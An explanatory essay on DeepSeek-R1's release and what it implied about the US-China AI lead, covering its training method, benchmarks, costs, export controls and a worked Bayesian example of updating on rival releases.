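# What a rival's unexpected AI release says about the race: DeepSeek-R1 and its successors

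## What DeepSeek-R1 was and why it surprised people

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released on 20 January 2025. On hard problems in mathematics and programming it came close to o1, which the American company OpenAI had finished only the month before, and DeepSeek charged a small fraction of o1's price. Many American investors and commentators had assumed that Chinese developers were well behind. R1 is therefore a much-discussed example of a recurring problem, which is how much a competitor's unexpected success should change anyone's view of how capable AI has become, how far ahead the leading developers are, and how much pressure they are under to hurry. A developer in a hurry has less time to test a system, and a very capable system with too little testing might cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, a permanent loss of human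 control or comparable mass harm.

R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI (2024), in *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*, described its own first models of this type as designed to "spend more time thinking before they respond". DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps o1's weights private and sells access. R1 also came from China, which is subject to US export controls on advanced chips and chip-making tools. Charles Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, dates the original controls to October 2022 and a tighter version to a year later. The controls were meant to preserve an American advantage in computing power, which is a large part of why a strong Chinese model surprised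 people.

### How DeepSeek built R1, and how good it was

DeepSeek started from V3, a conventional language model it had released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company turned V3's base version into a reasoning model. The model made sixteen attempts at each problem, and all the problems had answers a computer could check. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known solution, or ran each piece of code against test cases. It awarded points for a correct result and for laying out the working in the required format, but did not grade the working itself. The training algorithm then subtracted the average reward of the sixteen attempts from each attempt's reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and adjusted the model's weights to make the better-than-average attempts more probable.

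A trial version called R1-Zero had only this reward-based training, known as reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of working grew longer, although nobody had asked for longer ones, but they were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the team added thousands of examples of readable working, a round of training on a broader set of example answers, and more reinforcement learning.

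The scores below are some of those Guo and colleagues report. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating.

| Test | What it asks for | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics problems | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | contest-style programming | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
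| Codeforces rating | contest programming | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science questions | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code in several languages | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | recall of obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 leads o1 by at most 2.5 points on any benchmark here, but trails it by about 8 points on Aider-Polyglot and 17 on SimpleQA. The small gaps probably mean nothing in either direction, because DeepSeek's staff had difficulty reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China and took o1's scores from official reports instead of running the two models side by side. Reasoning training doubled V3's AIME score but improved code editing and factual recall much less, so the gains were mostly on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

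DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Release*, advertised performance "on par with OpenAI-o1". This claim is fair for mathematics and contest programming but generous elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek's r1*, a long review from the week of the release, judged R1 "a notch below o1" and further behind both o1 Pro, a more expensive version, and the forthcoming o3. The newsletter Second Thoughts largely agreed in *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, adding that first reactions were probably too favorable because people enjoyed R1's less corporate style and liked being able to read its full reasoning, which OpenAI hid for o1.

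The price advantage is harder to dispute. VentureBeat listed o1 at $15 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and $60 per million output tokens, about 27 times R1's prices of $0.55 and $2.19. List prices can mislead if the cheaper model writes far more text to reach the same answer. But in one result that Mowshowitz collected, R1 matched o1-preview on PlanBench, a test of planning, and cost 21 times less to run. These figures are what users paid, not what R1 cost to develop, which is a separate dispute.

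### From o1-preview to R1 in 130 days

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. On 20 November, 69 days later, *DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview is Now Live* (DeepSeek, 2024) announced a reasoning model and claimed that it performed at o1-preview's level on two mathematics tests. DeepSeek offered this early model only through a website and did not publish its weights. *Reasoning Revealed*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported a limit of 50 messages a day. In December, DeepSeek released V3 and OpenAI released the finished o1. The version of o1 in DeepSeek's comparison is labelled o1-1217, for 17 December. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview and 34 days after the December version of o1.

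The lead is the number of months by which the follower's best system trails the leader's best system of equal ability. Neither figure quite measures this, because it requires a match in ability as well as two dates. In the outside tests that Mowshowitz gathered, R1 did at least as well as o1-preview but overall fell a little short of o1. On that evidence, the gap in January 2025 was roughly between one month and a little over four, though this range covers only one type of task.

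It also covers only the public lead, the gap between released systems. The internal lead, the gap between each side's best systems, released or not, may have been much longer. Second Thoughts points out that OpenAI had worked on the techniques behind o1 for years before showing anyone a product, and guesses that DeepSeek began in earnest only after o1-preview appeared. If so, DeepSeek did in about four months what had taken OpenAI years. But OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, which saves a follower most of the dead ends.

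People who followed Chinese AI closely had two warnings before R1, the November preview and then V3. V3 impressed specialists, but the excitement was muted, according to Second Thoughts, because the field had already moved on to reasoning models. The people most surprised in January seem to have been those who had not been watching. According to *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the conventional wisdom until then was that the United States had a decisive advantage in the most advanced language models. Specialists and investors had expected different things, so R1 surprised them to different degrees.

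### The market fall and the Sputnik comparison

Markets reacted a week after the release. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, fell by 17% according to CSIS and 18% according to Mok, who puts the loss at $589 billion. They rose by about 9% the next day, which left them roughly a tenth below their earlier price. American technology stocks as a whole lost $1 trillion in a single day, according to *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* (2025), a commentary by Huw Roberts for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London.

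The fall in Nvidia's share price is a poor measure of how much of its lead the United States had lost. RUSI gives two reasons for the panic. Investors learned that a competitive model might need less computing power than they had assumed, and that American AI companies faced stiffer Chinese competition. Only the second reason concerns the lead, since lower demand for computing power would hurt Nvidia whichever country was ahead. Even the worry about demand was open to question. CSIS expected cheaper training to increase total demand for chips because more organisations would then train models. *DeepSeek*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a broader fear that the whole American AI industry was overvalued.

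Marc Andreessen, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies used the phrase as the title of a 2025 brief, *'AI's Sputnik Moment'*. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans concluded that they had fallen behind in space, and the government founded NASA soon afterwards. Fareed Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, argued that R1 was in some ways the bigger event. He wrote that few people in 1957 believed the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one, whereas DeepSeek was a private company competing in a field where Americans had assumed that their money, chips and inventiveness would keep them well ahead.

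CSIS objected that DeepSeek still depended on American-made hardware, while Sputnik had owed little to American expertise. It added that a single launch cannot decide the competition in AI, which consists of many successive improvements, with each side building on the other's published research. RUSI argued that a genuine Sputnik moment would require China to surpass American capabilities, and found little sign of that. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques, and because DeepSeek had published its models, they could adopt the rest and apply them with more computing power.

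The objectors to the Sputnik comparison have the better case on the facts, because Sputnik did something no American satellite had done, whereas R1 did what o1 had already done, slightly less well. Yet CSIS itself concluded that the gap was narrower than people had assumed, which is most of Zakaria's claim. Both camps agree that Americans had overestimated their lead, and they disagree about whether that justifies the comparison to Sputnik. CSIS also noted that three other Chinese labs had announced models they claimed could match o1, and thought the government had likely orchestrated the timing. It offered no evidence for this, and Mok considered it unlikely that the state had planned DeepSeek's rise.

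### What a rival's release is evidence of

Part of the confusion in January 2025 came from treating R1 as a single piece of news. A rival's release can be evidence about what the frontier (the most capable AI systems at a given date) can do, about the lead, and about race pressure (the incentive to develop or release faster because a rival may get there first). The same release may be strong evidence about one of these and almost no evidence about another.

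Suppose someone is considering the claim that Chinese developers trail American ones by more than a year. Their prior is the probability they gave the claim before R1 appeared, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The change from one to the other should depend on the likelihood, which is how probable a release like R1 would be if the claim were true, compared with how probable it would be if the claim were false. A near-match for o1 within weeks of o1's completion would be very strange if the gap were more than a year but unremarkable if it were a few months, so R1 counts heavily against the claim. An event that is equally probable either way should leave the prior unchanged, however much press coverage it gets.

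By that standard, R1 was weak evidence about the state of the art. OpenAI had already shown with o1 that a machine could do what R1 did, and had introduced a stronger successor, o3, as The Decoder noted in its report on the release. Someone who knew about both models had little reason to think AI was more capable after R1's release than before it. But the paper also showed outsiders that a simple method was enough to produce strong reasoning. That affects how quickly everyone will progress, though it is not obvious by how much. Mowshowitz thought R1 shortened the time to more advanced AI. After reading the reasoning R1 wrote out, he also tentatively moved towards thinking that computing power alone would not take the approach very far, because the reasoning looked so ordinary.

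R1 was strong evidence about the lead in released systems, but weaker evidence about the lead in internal ones. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, told the newsletter Second Thoughts that it was "safe to assume" that almost every major developer had a model of o1's level internally. The newsletter also reported rumours that Google and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's American competitors, had something at o3's level or better. If so, R1 overtook companies that had chosen to wait before releasing their models, and they were in a better position than they appeared to be.

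Race pressure is harder to judge because it depends on what people believe about the lead, which can change a good deal while the lead itself stays the same. Engineers at OpenAI may have learned little from R1 about where they stood, but investors and politicians learned a great deal, or thought they did. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Second Thoughts quotes a report in The Information that Meta had set up several "war rooms" to analyze DeepSeek's model and improve its own. DeepSeek also added to the pressure by publishing R1's weights, which it cannot take back. Any company can now start from R1, so a leading developer faces more rivals close behind it.

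Race pressure affects safety through the safety margin, which is the time, testing and safeguards available to a developer before it builds or releases a system. More pressure does not automatically mean less safety, because a developer may cut its testing or may keep the testing and give up something else, such as features or profit. R1's test scores don't show which of these OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would do, so answering that requires evidence of how those companies behaved after January 2025.

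## Stating what was expected before the release

To use R1 as evidence about the American lead, an observer has to start from what they believed before seeing its test scores. They list the leads they consider possible, give each a prior probability, and estimate how likely a Chinese developer would have been to release a model like R1 by January 2025 if the lead were that size. Estimating these likelihoods is the hard part, because it is easier to remember thinking that China was behind than to say how many months behind, or what a developer that far behind could have released by then.

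### What people had predicted before 2025

*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, collects earlier predictions about Chinese AI. The poster wanted to show that prominent members had underestimated China and had not admitted it. The poster chose the quotations in hindsight to make that point, so they are not a fair sample and can't show who forecast best or how common each view was. The post is still a useful record of what some people who had thought hard about AI believed before R1.

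Several of them thought China was hardly competing. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, had said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". *The AGI race between the US and China doesn't exist*, a 2023 essay by a LessWrong user called Eva_B, argued that China had neither the resources nor the wish to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by scaling up language models. The collected quotation omits that last phrase, which makes the claim sound broader than it was. Eva_B expected either that Chinese language models would stay weak, or that a developer would release a powerful one that broke the censorship rules and the government would shut it down. This comes closer to a likelihood than anything else in the collection. R1 was strong and stayed available, so it counts heavily against Eva_B's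 view.

*China-AI forecasts*, another post in the collection, reached a similar conclusion from economic history. Few middle-income countries have become rich, and nearly all the rich ones without oil are democracies with the rule of law. The post concluded that without political reform, China was "very unlikely" to mount a meaningful challenge to American and allied AI companies. One commenter objected that the national average income hides coastal provinces with 480 million people and incomes near the rich-country threshold, but also rated Baidu's best model below GPT-4. Another commenter predicted that China would build AGI within about a year of an American lab, or within two to four years if it somehow lacked the key ideas.

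OpenAI expected a shorter lead. The Washington Times (2025) reported a talk by Katrina Mulligan, who works on the company's ties with military and intelligence officials. She said that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told senior US officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. R1 followed o1-preview by a little over four months, so the timing was about right. According to Mulligan, though, OpenAI had not expected the first lab to catch up to be Chinese. She was speaking in June 2025, after R1's release, and a forecast recounted afterwards deserves less trust than one recorded beforehand.

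In October 2024 the investor Nathan Benaich predicted in his annual *State of AI* report that an open-source alternative to o1 would surpass it on a range of benchmarks within a year (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*). He did not specify a country. Forecasters on Metaculus gave an 83% chance of "yes" to a question about China, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), which resolved as "yes" in May 2024. That question covered only whether such a lab would exist, not how far behind OpenAI it would be, so the high probability is compatible with either a long or a short lead for OpenAI.

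Some people in China were more confident. A reply to *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) quotes the podcaster Steve Hsu, who returned from Beijing reporting "quiet confidence" among investors and technologists that China would not fall far behind in the race to AGI.

Commenters on the LessWrong collection also disagreed about whether R1 was a surprise. One thought everyone had expected China to be a fast follower, copying American advances soon after they appeared. Another said almost nobody had heard of DeepSeek before V3. Similarly, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Willison (2025) quotes, wrote that most people loosely following AI at the start of 2025 probably knew of no Chinese labs.

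Both commenters can be right, because they have different events in mind. Suppose an observer in 2024 gave DeepSeek a one in fifty chance of being the Chinese lab that caught up. That chance is the same whether the American lead is three months or twelve, so it cancels out when the observer compares those two possibilities. The comparison depends on how likely it is, under each lead, that some Chinese developer releases a model like R1. DeepSeek's obscurity therefore made R1 more surprising without making it stronger evidence about the lead.

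We can't derive a likelihood from many of the collected statements. Leahy replied that his remark had described the situation two years earlier, when only American companies were driving the race, and compared it to saying in 2006 that there was no recession. A claim without a date gives no probability for January 2025. Other statements concern what the Chinese government wants. One commenter, pressed on what would prove that a government was racing to AGI, suggested a dramatic step such as concentrating large amounts of computing power in nationalised projects. R1 came from a private company, so it is weak evidence about the government's aims.

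The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, a sceptic about the Chinese threat, did better by writing down tests in advance. In November 2024 he asked readers to check after 12 months whether the world's best AI data centre was in mainland China, and after 18 months whether they were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was undeniably better than any Western one. He also asked them to compare what they did and did not see with what they had believed that November. R1 roughly matched an existing American model, so it did not meet the second test. Someone who held Gwern's view therefore had less reason to change their mind in January 2025 than someone who held Eva_B's.

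### An invented example with three possible leads

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works. An observer in autumn 2024 assigns a prior probability of 0.4 to an American lead over Chinese developers of at least 12 months, 0.4 to a lead of about 6 months, and 0.2 to a lead of at most 3 months. The event is that a Chinese developer releases a reasoning model in the class of o1-preview or better by the end of January 2025.

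OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. With a lead of at least 12 months, no Chinese match should appear before September 2025, so a release by January would require unusual luck or a smaller gap in this skill than in general. The observer gives a release by January a likelihood of 0.1 in this case. If the lead is six months, a match would be expected around March 2025, so January is early but quite possible, and the likelihood is 0.4. If the lead is three months or less, a Chinese developer could have matched o1-preview by December. The observer sets the likelihood at 0.8 rather than higher because a developer may hold back a finished model.

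The overall probability of the release is the sum of each prior multiplied by its likelihood:

0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.36

If the release happens, each lead's posterior is its share of that total. If it does not, the same calculation uses the probabilities of no release: 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Multiplied by the priors, these give 0.36, 0.24 and 0.04, which sum to 0.64.

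| Size of the lead | Prior | Likelihood of an R1-like release | Posterior after the release | Posterior without a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 12 months | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1/9 (0.11) | 9/16 (0.56) |
| About 6 months | 0.40 | 0.4 | 4/9 (0.44) | 6/16 (0.38) |
| At most 3 months | 0.20 | 0.8 | 4/9 (0.44) | 1/16 (0.06) |

The release is mostly evidence against the longest lead. Before it, the observer thought a lead of at least 12 months was twice as likely as a lead of at most 3 months. Afterwards, they think the longer lead is a quarter as likely as the shorter one, because the release was eight times as probable under the shorter lead. The probability they give to a six-month lead hardly changes.

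Now take the average of the two possible posteriors for the longest lead, weighting each by the probability of ending up there:

0.36 × 1/9 + 0.64 × 9/16 = 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40

This equals the prior. The same calculation gives 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 for the six-month lead and 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 for the shortest lead, which also equal their priors. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence: the average of an observer's possible posteriors, weighted by their probability, must equal the prior. An observer who expected to be less confident on average after January would already have a reason to be less confident now.

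The two changes can differ in size. A release lowers the longest lead by 29 points, and no release raises it by 16. The smaller change is more likely, and the two cancel out when each is multiplied by its probability.

Suppose an investor had instead given the three leads prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. With the same likelihoods, the investor would have put the chance of an R1-like release at only 0.21, and after the release would still see a one-in-three chance of a lead of at least 12 months. The investor is more surprised than the first observer and revises their beliefs more, but ends up expecting a longer lead. Someone can therefore be shocked by R1 and still think the United States is well ahead.

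### The long wait for R1's successor

If a release shortens the estimated lead, months without one must lengthen it. DeepSeek had such a gap, as its next major model, V4, came more than a year after R1. In January 2026 OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team published a review of the year since R1, which the Chinese portal NetEase reprinted. The review described China's progress in 2025 as uneven, and cited training delays, outages and "delayed next-generation releases" as signs that Chinese developers lacked computing power. In the same week, the press was still speculating about a major DeepSeek release around the Lunar New Year, according to The Star's *OpenAI expects another 'seismic shock' from China*.

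The invented example can be extended to cover the wait for DeepSeek's next major model. The observer starts 2025 with posteriors of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9 for a long, medium and short lead, and gives DeepSeek a 0.3, 0.6 or 0.8 chance, respectively, of releasing that model within a year. After a year without a release, the posteriors become about 0.23, 0.52 and 0.26. The probability of a lead of at least 12 months has doubled, although it remains well below the original 0.4. The probability of the shortest lead has fallen from 0.44 to 0.26, which reverses most of the increase that followed R1.

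A real observer should probably move less than this. A company may be slow for reasons that would apply whatever the size of the lead, such as a change of chip supplier or a decision to wait for a better model, and those reasons bring the three probabilities closer together. DeepSeek is also only one of several Chinese developers, so an estimate for China as a whole must also consider what the others released during DeepSeek's quiet year. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released its open-weight model Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Lambert wrote that some Chinese labs had started building models from scratch only after seeing DeepSeek's success.

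People inside Chinese companies were cautious at the end of that year. The Decoder reported that Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought three to five years was a realistic time to catch up. Their judgements are useful because they knew their own companies' limits. But Lin's estimate was about overtaking, and a company can stay a few months behind the leader for years without overtaking it.

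Forecasts with a definite outcome make it easier to notice when nothing happens. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* tracks a prediction that a Chinese lab will overtake the American leaders on a major public leaderboard. The prediction was still unresolved in July 2026. Each month without a Chinese model in first place is slight evidence against a very short American lead. Newspapers don't report that nothing changed, so observers have to keep count themselves.

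### Why an expected shock changes little

OpenAI's review also said that "another seismic shock" like DeepSeek's first release was possible and could involve hardware, but it gave no probability. The Star's headline presented such a shock as expected, although its article said only that another one "could be on the cards".

An observer who fully expects a shock has already taken most of it into account. Suppose they think there is a 0.9 chance of another striking Chinese release and a 0.4 chance that the lead is at least 12 months. Because they give only a 0.1 chance to no release, conservation of expected evidence keeps their posterior for the long lead between 0.33 and 0.44 if the release comes, whatever the likelihoods are. If it doesn't come, the posterior can end up anywhere from 0 to 1, so the absence of a release would be bigger news to this observer than its arrival.

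Someone who was sure in January 2026 that DeepSeek would soon publish a new model could still have been unsure whether it would trail the best American models by two months or by ten. They would then learn almost nothing from the release itself but could learn a lot from the model's test results. A forecast should therefore give a likelihood to each of several outcomes, such as a model that matches the current American leader, one that matches last year's, and no model at all.

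### Ways of miscounting the evidence

An observer might count V3 in December 2024, R1 in January and the fall in Nvidia's share price a week later as three separate surprises. Applying the likelihoods from the invented example once for each would lower the probability of a lead of at least 12 months from 40% to 0.3%, and raise that of a lead of at most 3 months from 20% to 80%. Applying them only once, for R1, gives 11% and 44%.

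The three events were not independent. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, so anyone who knew how good V3 was should already have thought a strong reasoning model more probable, whatever the size of the lead. The November preview of R1 made it more probable still. R1 did add some evidence, since Mok compares V3 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's conventional model, and R1 with o1. But the likelihood should be the probability of R1 given everything DeepSeek had already shown. That might be 0.6 under the longest lead and 0.8 under the shortest, instead of 0.1 and 0.8, and people should have changed their minds mostly after the earlier releases.

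The share-price fall adds even less information. It was a fair hint to someone who knew nothing about AI that something important had happened, but it added nothing once they had read R1's test results, because investors were reacting to the same results.

A commentary in Fortune (2025) shows how such a count can grow. After discussing DeepSeek's models, it called a cheaper model from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, a "third bombshell". It then counted a Hong Kong lab's weaker version of R1 as a fourth advance and concluded that the two countries were "quickly converging on a tie". ByteDance's model added some evidence because a different company had made it. The Hong Kong model was mainly evidence that R1 was easy to imitate. A good check is to ask how much the latest item would have surprised someone who already knew about the earlier ones.

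A related error is to revise an estimate of the lead because of media attention. On 31 January CFR described Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington as "all fixated on one thing" that week. DeepSeek had published R1 and its scores eleven days earlier, and the lead had not changed since. A year later Siegler, in *DeepSought*, called the episode "more of a hiccup", while granting that it had been partly a wake-up call. If someone's estimate of the lead changed more on 27 January, when markets fell, than on the day of R1's release or of the November preview, they were probably following the headlines.

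Some observers change their minds after every striking release but not when none appears. In the invented example, they would lower the probability of the longest lead to 0.11 after a release and leave it at 0.40 without one. Their average posterior is 0.36 × 0.11 + 0.64 × 0.40, or about 0.30. They can therefore predict in autumn 2024, before seeing any new evidence, that this probability will fall by ten points on average. Over several years, their estimate of the lead only gets shorter, because they never raise it during long quiet periods.

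The last error is to choose the prior after hearing the news. Suppose an observer reads about R1, decides that a long lead had always seemed unlikely, and adopts 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9 as their "prior". If they then update on R1, they have used it twice, and they end up at 2%, 33% and 65%. Hindsight can also make someone so sure they saw R1 coming that they do not change their mind at all. The commenter who remembered expecting some unknown Chinese lab to do something great was right to add "at least in my memory". A prior written down beforehand is much more reliable. Benaich publishes his predictions each October and grades them a year later, including the ones he got wrong, as Kahn notes.

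## What R1 showed about the sources of the American lead

A gap of a few months can have several causes, and each implies a different future. If DeepSeek had a cheaper way of training that American developers lacked, the lead might soon disappear. If DeepSeek depended on chips it had bought before the export controls tightened, it should fall behind as those chips become outdated. A developer that copies methods once others have shown they work will catch up after each breakthrough and fall behind again at the next. One that trains its models on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, may stay just behind the leader's products for years. And if American companies were keeping better systems to themselves, R1 had closed less of the gap than it seemed to.

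### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's reputation for cheap training comes largely from one figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a training cost of $5.576 million. The company trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip designed to comply with the first US controls. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final adjustments took 5,000. The cost figure is the total of 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

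The chip-hours are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used scaling laws, which are general formulas relating a model's size and training data to the computing it needs, to predict about 2.5 million hours. It concluded that DeepSeek's design still follows these laws. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* reproduces the cost of the main run, about $5.3 million, from the amount of text and DeepSeek's stated training speed. This only confirms that DeepSeek's own numbers are consistent with each other.

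The figure is the cost of one successful run. It leaves out earlier experiments, failed attempts, salaries and the purchase of the chips. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, called the figure plausible but pointed out that it was not the total cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips and had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. *DeepSeek’s True Training Cost* (2025) quotes Anton Shilov, who reported that SemiAnalysis put the cost of all of DeepSeek's servers at $1.6 billion. Some of this equipment was also used for financial modelling, since DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer.

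The estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips may come from a single source. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, also gave that number, but Stratechery guesses that he was repeating a post by SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel and had mistaken Hopper chips in general for H100s.

The cost of training R1 became public in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts it at $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. The final run took 80 hours on 512 H800s, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*. At $2 per GPU-hour, that run would cost about $82,000, so the published total presumably includes earlier stages.

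V3 was efficient to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse after eleven times as many chip-hours (30.84 million) on the H100, a better chip than V3's. But V3's final training run used only about 4% of the chips DeepSeek reportedly had, and much of the rest was presumably available for the experiments that made that run so cheap. Learning how to build V3 probably took many more chips than the final run did, so the run's low price is poor evidence that the American lead has little to do with chips.

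### Amodei's case that DeepSeek was on trend

In his late January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek's efficiency was normal for the industry and made chip controls more important. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and had called for stricter controls a few weeks earlier.

He began by explaining that models get steadily better as developers spend more on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Meanwhile, new ideas and better hardware keep reducing the cost of any given level of ability. Because a more capable model is worth so much, companies respond by spending the same amount or more on a better one. Developers also occasionally find a new kind of training to spend money on, as they did in 2024 with reinforcement learning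 for reasoning. Spending on it was still so small that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains.

Amodei then estimated what V3 should have cost. He guessed that the cost of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than those models, by enough to halve the expected training cost again. V3 could therefore have cost an eighth as much as the American models and still have been on trend. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $45 million, V3's $5.6 million was on trend, and if it means $30 million, V3 cost more than the trend predicted.

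The result depends heavily on the guess that costs fall fourfold a year. In 2020, Amodei's team had estimated that better algorithms reduced costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, V3 should have cost a little under a third as much as Sonnet, and V3 would have been well ahead of the trend. Amodei had reasons to prefer the higher rate, since the older estimate left out hardware and progress had probably accelerated. But he did not give Sonnet's exact cost, so readers can't check the comparison. His narrower point is safer. People had compared the price of one Chinese training run with the billions that American companies spend in total, and he thought DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs.

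He considered V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting, because R1 essentially replicated o1. He also expected that several companies would be able to build good reasoning models only briefly, until everyone was spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on that stage of training.

Amodei's case for export controls began with the claim that cheaper training methods would most help whoever had the most chips. He expected American companies to adopt whatever DeepSeek had discovered and apply it to far larger training runs. He also expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such systems, and China might take the lead by directing more of its talent and industry to military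 uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have them for a time, and they might make that advantage last because AI systems can help build better ones. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

### When DeepSeek bought its chips

Others concluded from R1 that the controls had failed. They reasoned that if a Chinese company could come close to o1 despite two rounds of restrictions, the restrictions had not preserved much of a lead. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, recalls that DeepSeek's rise set off a debate about this. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes the milder position that controls cannot completely prevent a country from building models near the frontier.

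The two readings depend on which chips DeepSeek had and when it got them. Wccftech's *AI markets were deceived to believe in DeepSeek low training costs* reports SemiAnalysis's account of the earliest purchase, and Shilov and Amodei describe the later purchases.

| Chip | US rules on sales to China | DeepSeek's reported supply |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | legal until 2022 | 10,000, bought by High-Flyer in 2021 |
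| H800 | legal until October 2023 | about 10,000 |
| H100 | illegal since its release | about 10,000 |
| H20 | legal in January 2025 | most of the remaining Hopper chips |

DeepSeek says it trained V3 and R1 on H800s. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed it had delivered R1's chips before the restrictions took effect, and that DeepSeek had used A100s for a smaller prototype. If so, DeepSeek built R1 on hardware it could legally buy. Amodei thought any H100s must have been smuggled, but he noted Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek had fully complied with the controls.

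This counts against the first version of the controls. The H800 had the same computing power as the H100 and was mainly slower at moving data, so for about a year Chinese companies could buy nearly what the rules were meant to deny them. R1 is weak evidence about the October 2023 version, because a company that had already stocked up on chips could have built the model whether or not the new rules were working.

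R1 doesn't confirm Amodei's forecast either. He wrote that the controls weren't designed to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, and that a billion dollars of trade is much easier to hide than a hundred billion. He may be right, but DeepSeek's 50,000 chips don't show whether the controls would stop millions. DeepSeek's chief executive gave better evidence that a lack of chips was holding his company back. He said before R1 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had no need to excuse a delay then, though as a Chinese executive he did have an interest in seeing the bans lifted.

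Much of the dispute is about what the export controls are for. R1 is strong evidence that they failed if their purpose was to keep every Chinese developer away from the frontier. If the purpose was to keep China from matching America's largest computing projects, R1 is weak evidence either way, and the test is whether Chinese developers fall behind as those projects grow.

### Copying a method that is known to work

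Amodei wrote that producing R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap", and the $294,000 cost published eight months later supports this. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning training worked, a company with a strong conventional model could get most of the benefit for a small fraction of that model's cost.

A LessWrong commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* objected that Amodei had not mentioned R1-Zero, the trial version that learned to reason from rewards alone. The commenter noted that the team behind ARC Prize, a machine-reasoning competition, considered R1-Zero much more important than R1, and asked whether the large American labs already knew that this method would work. If they did, DeepSeek had rediscovered their method and the American lead in ideas was intact; otherwise, DeepSeek was ahead of them on at least one idea. OpenAI has not published enough detail about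 o1's training method to settle this.

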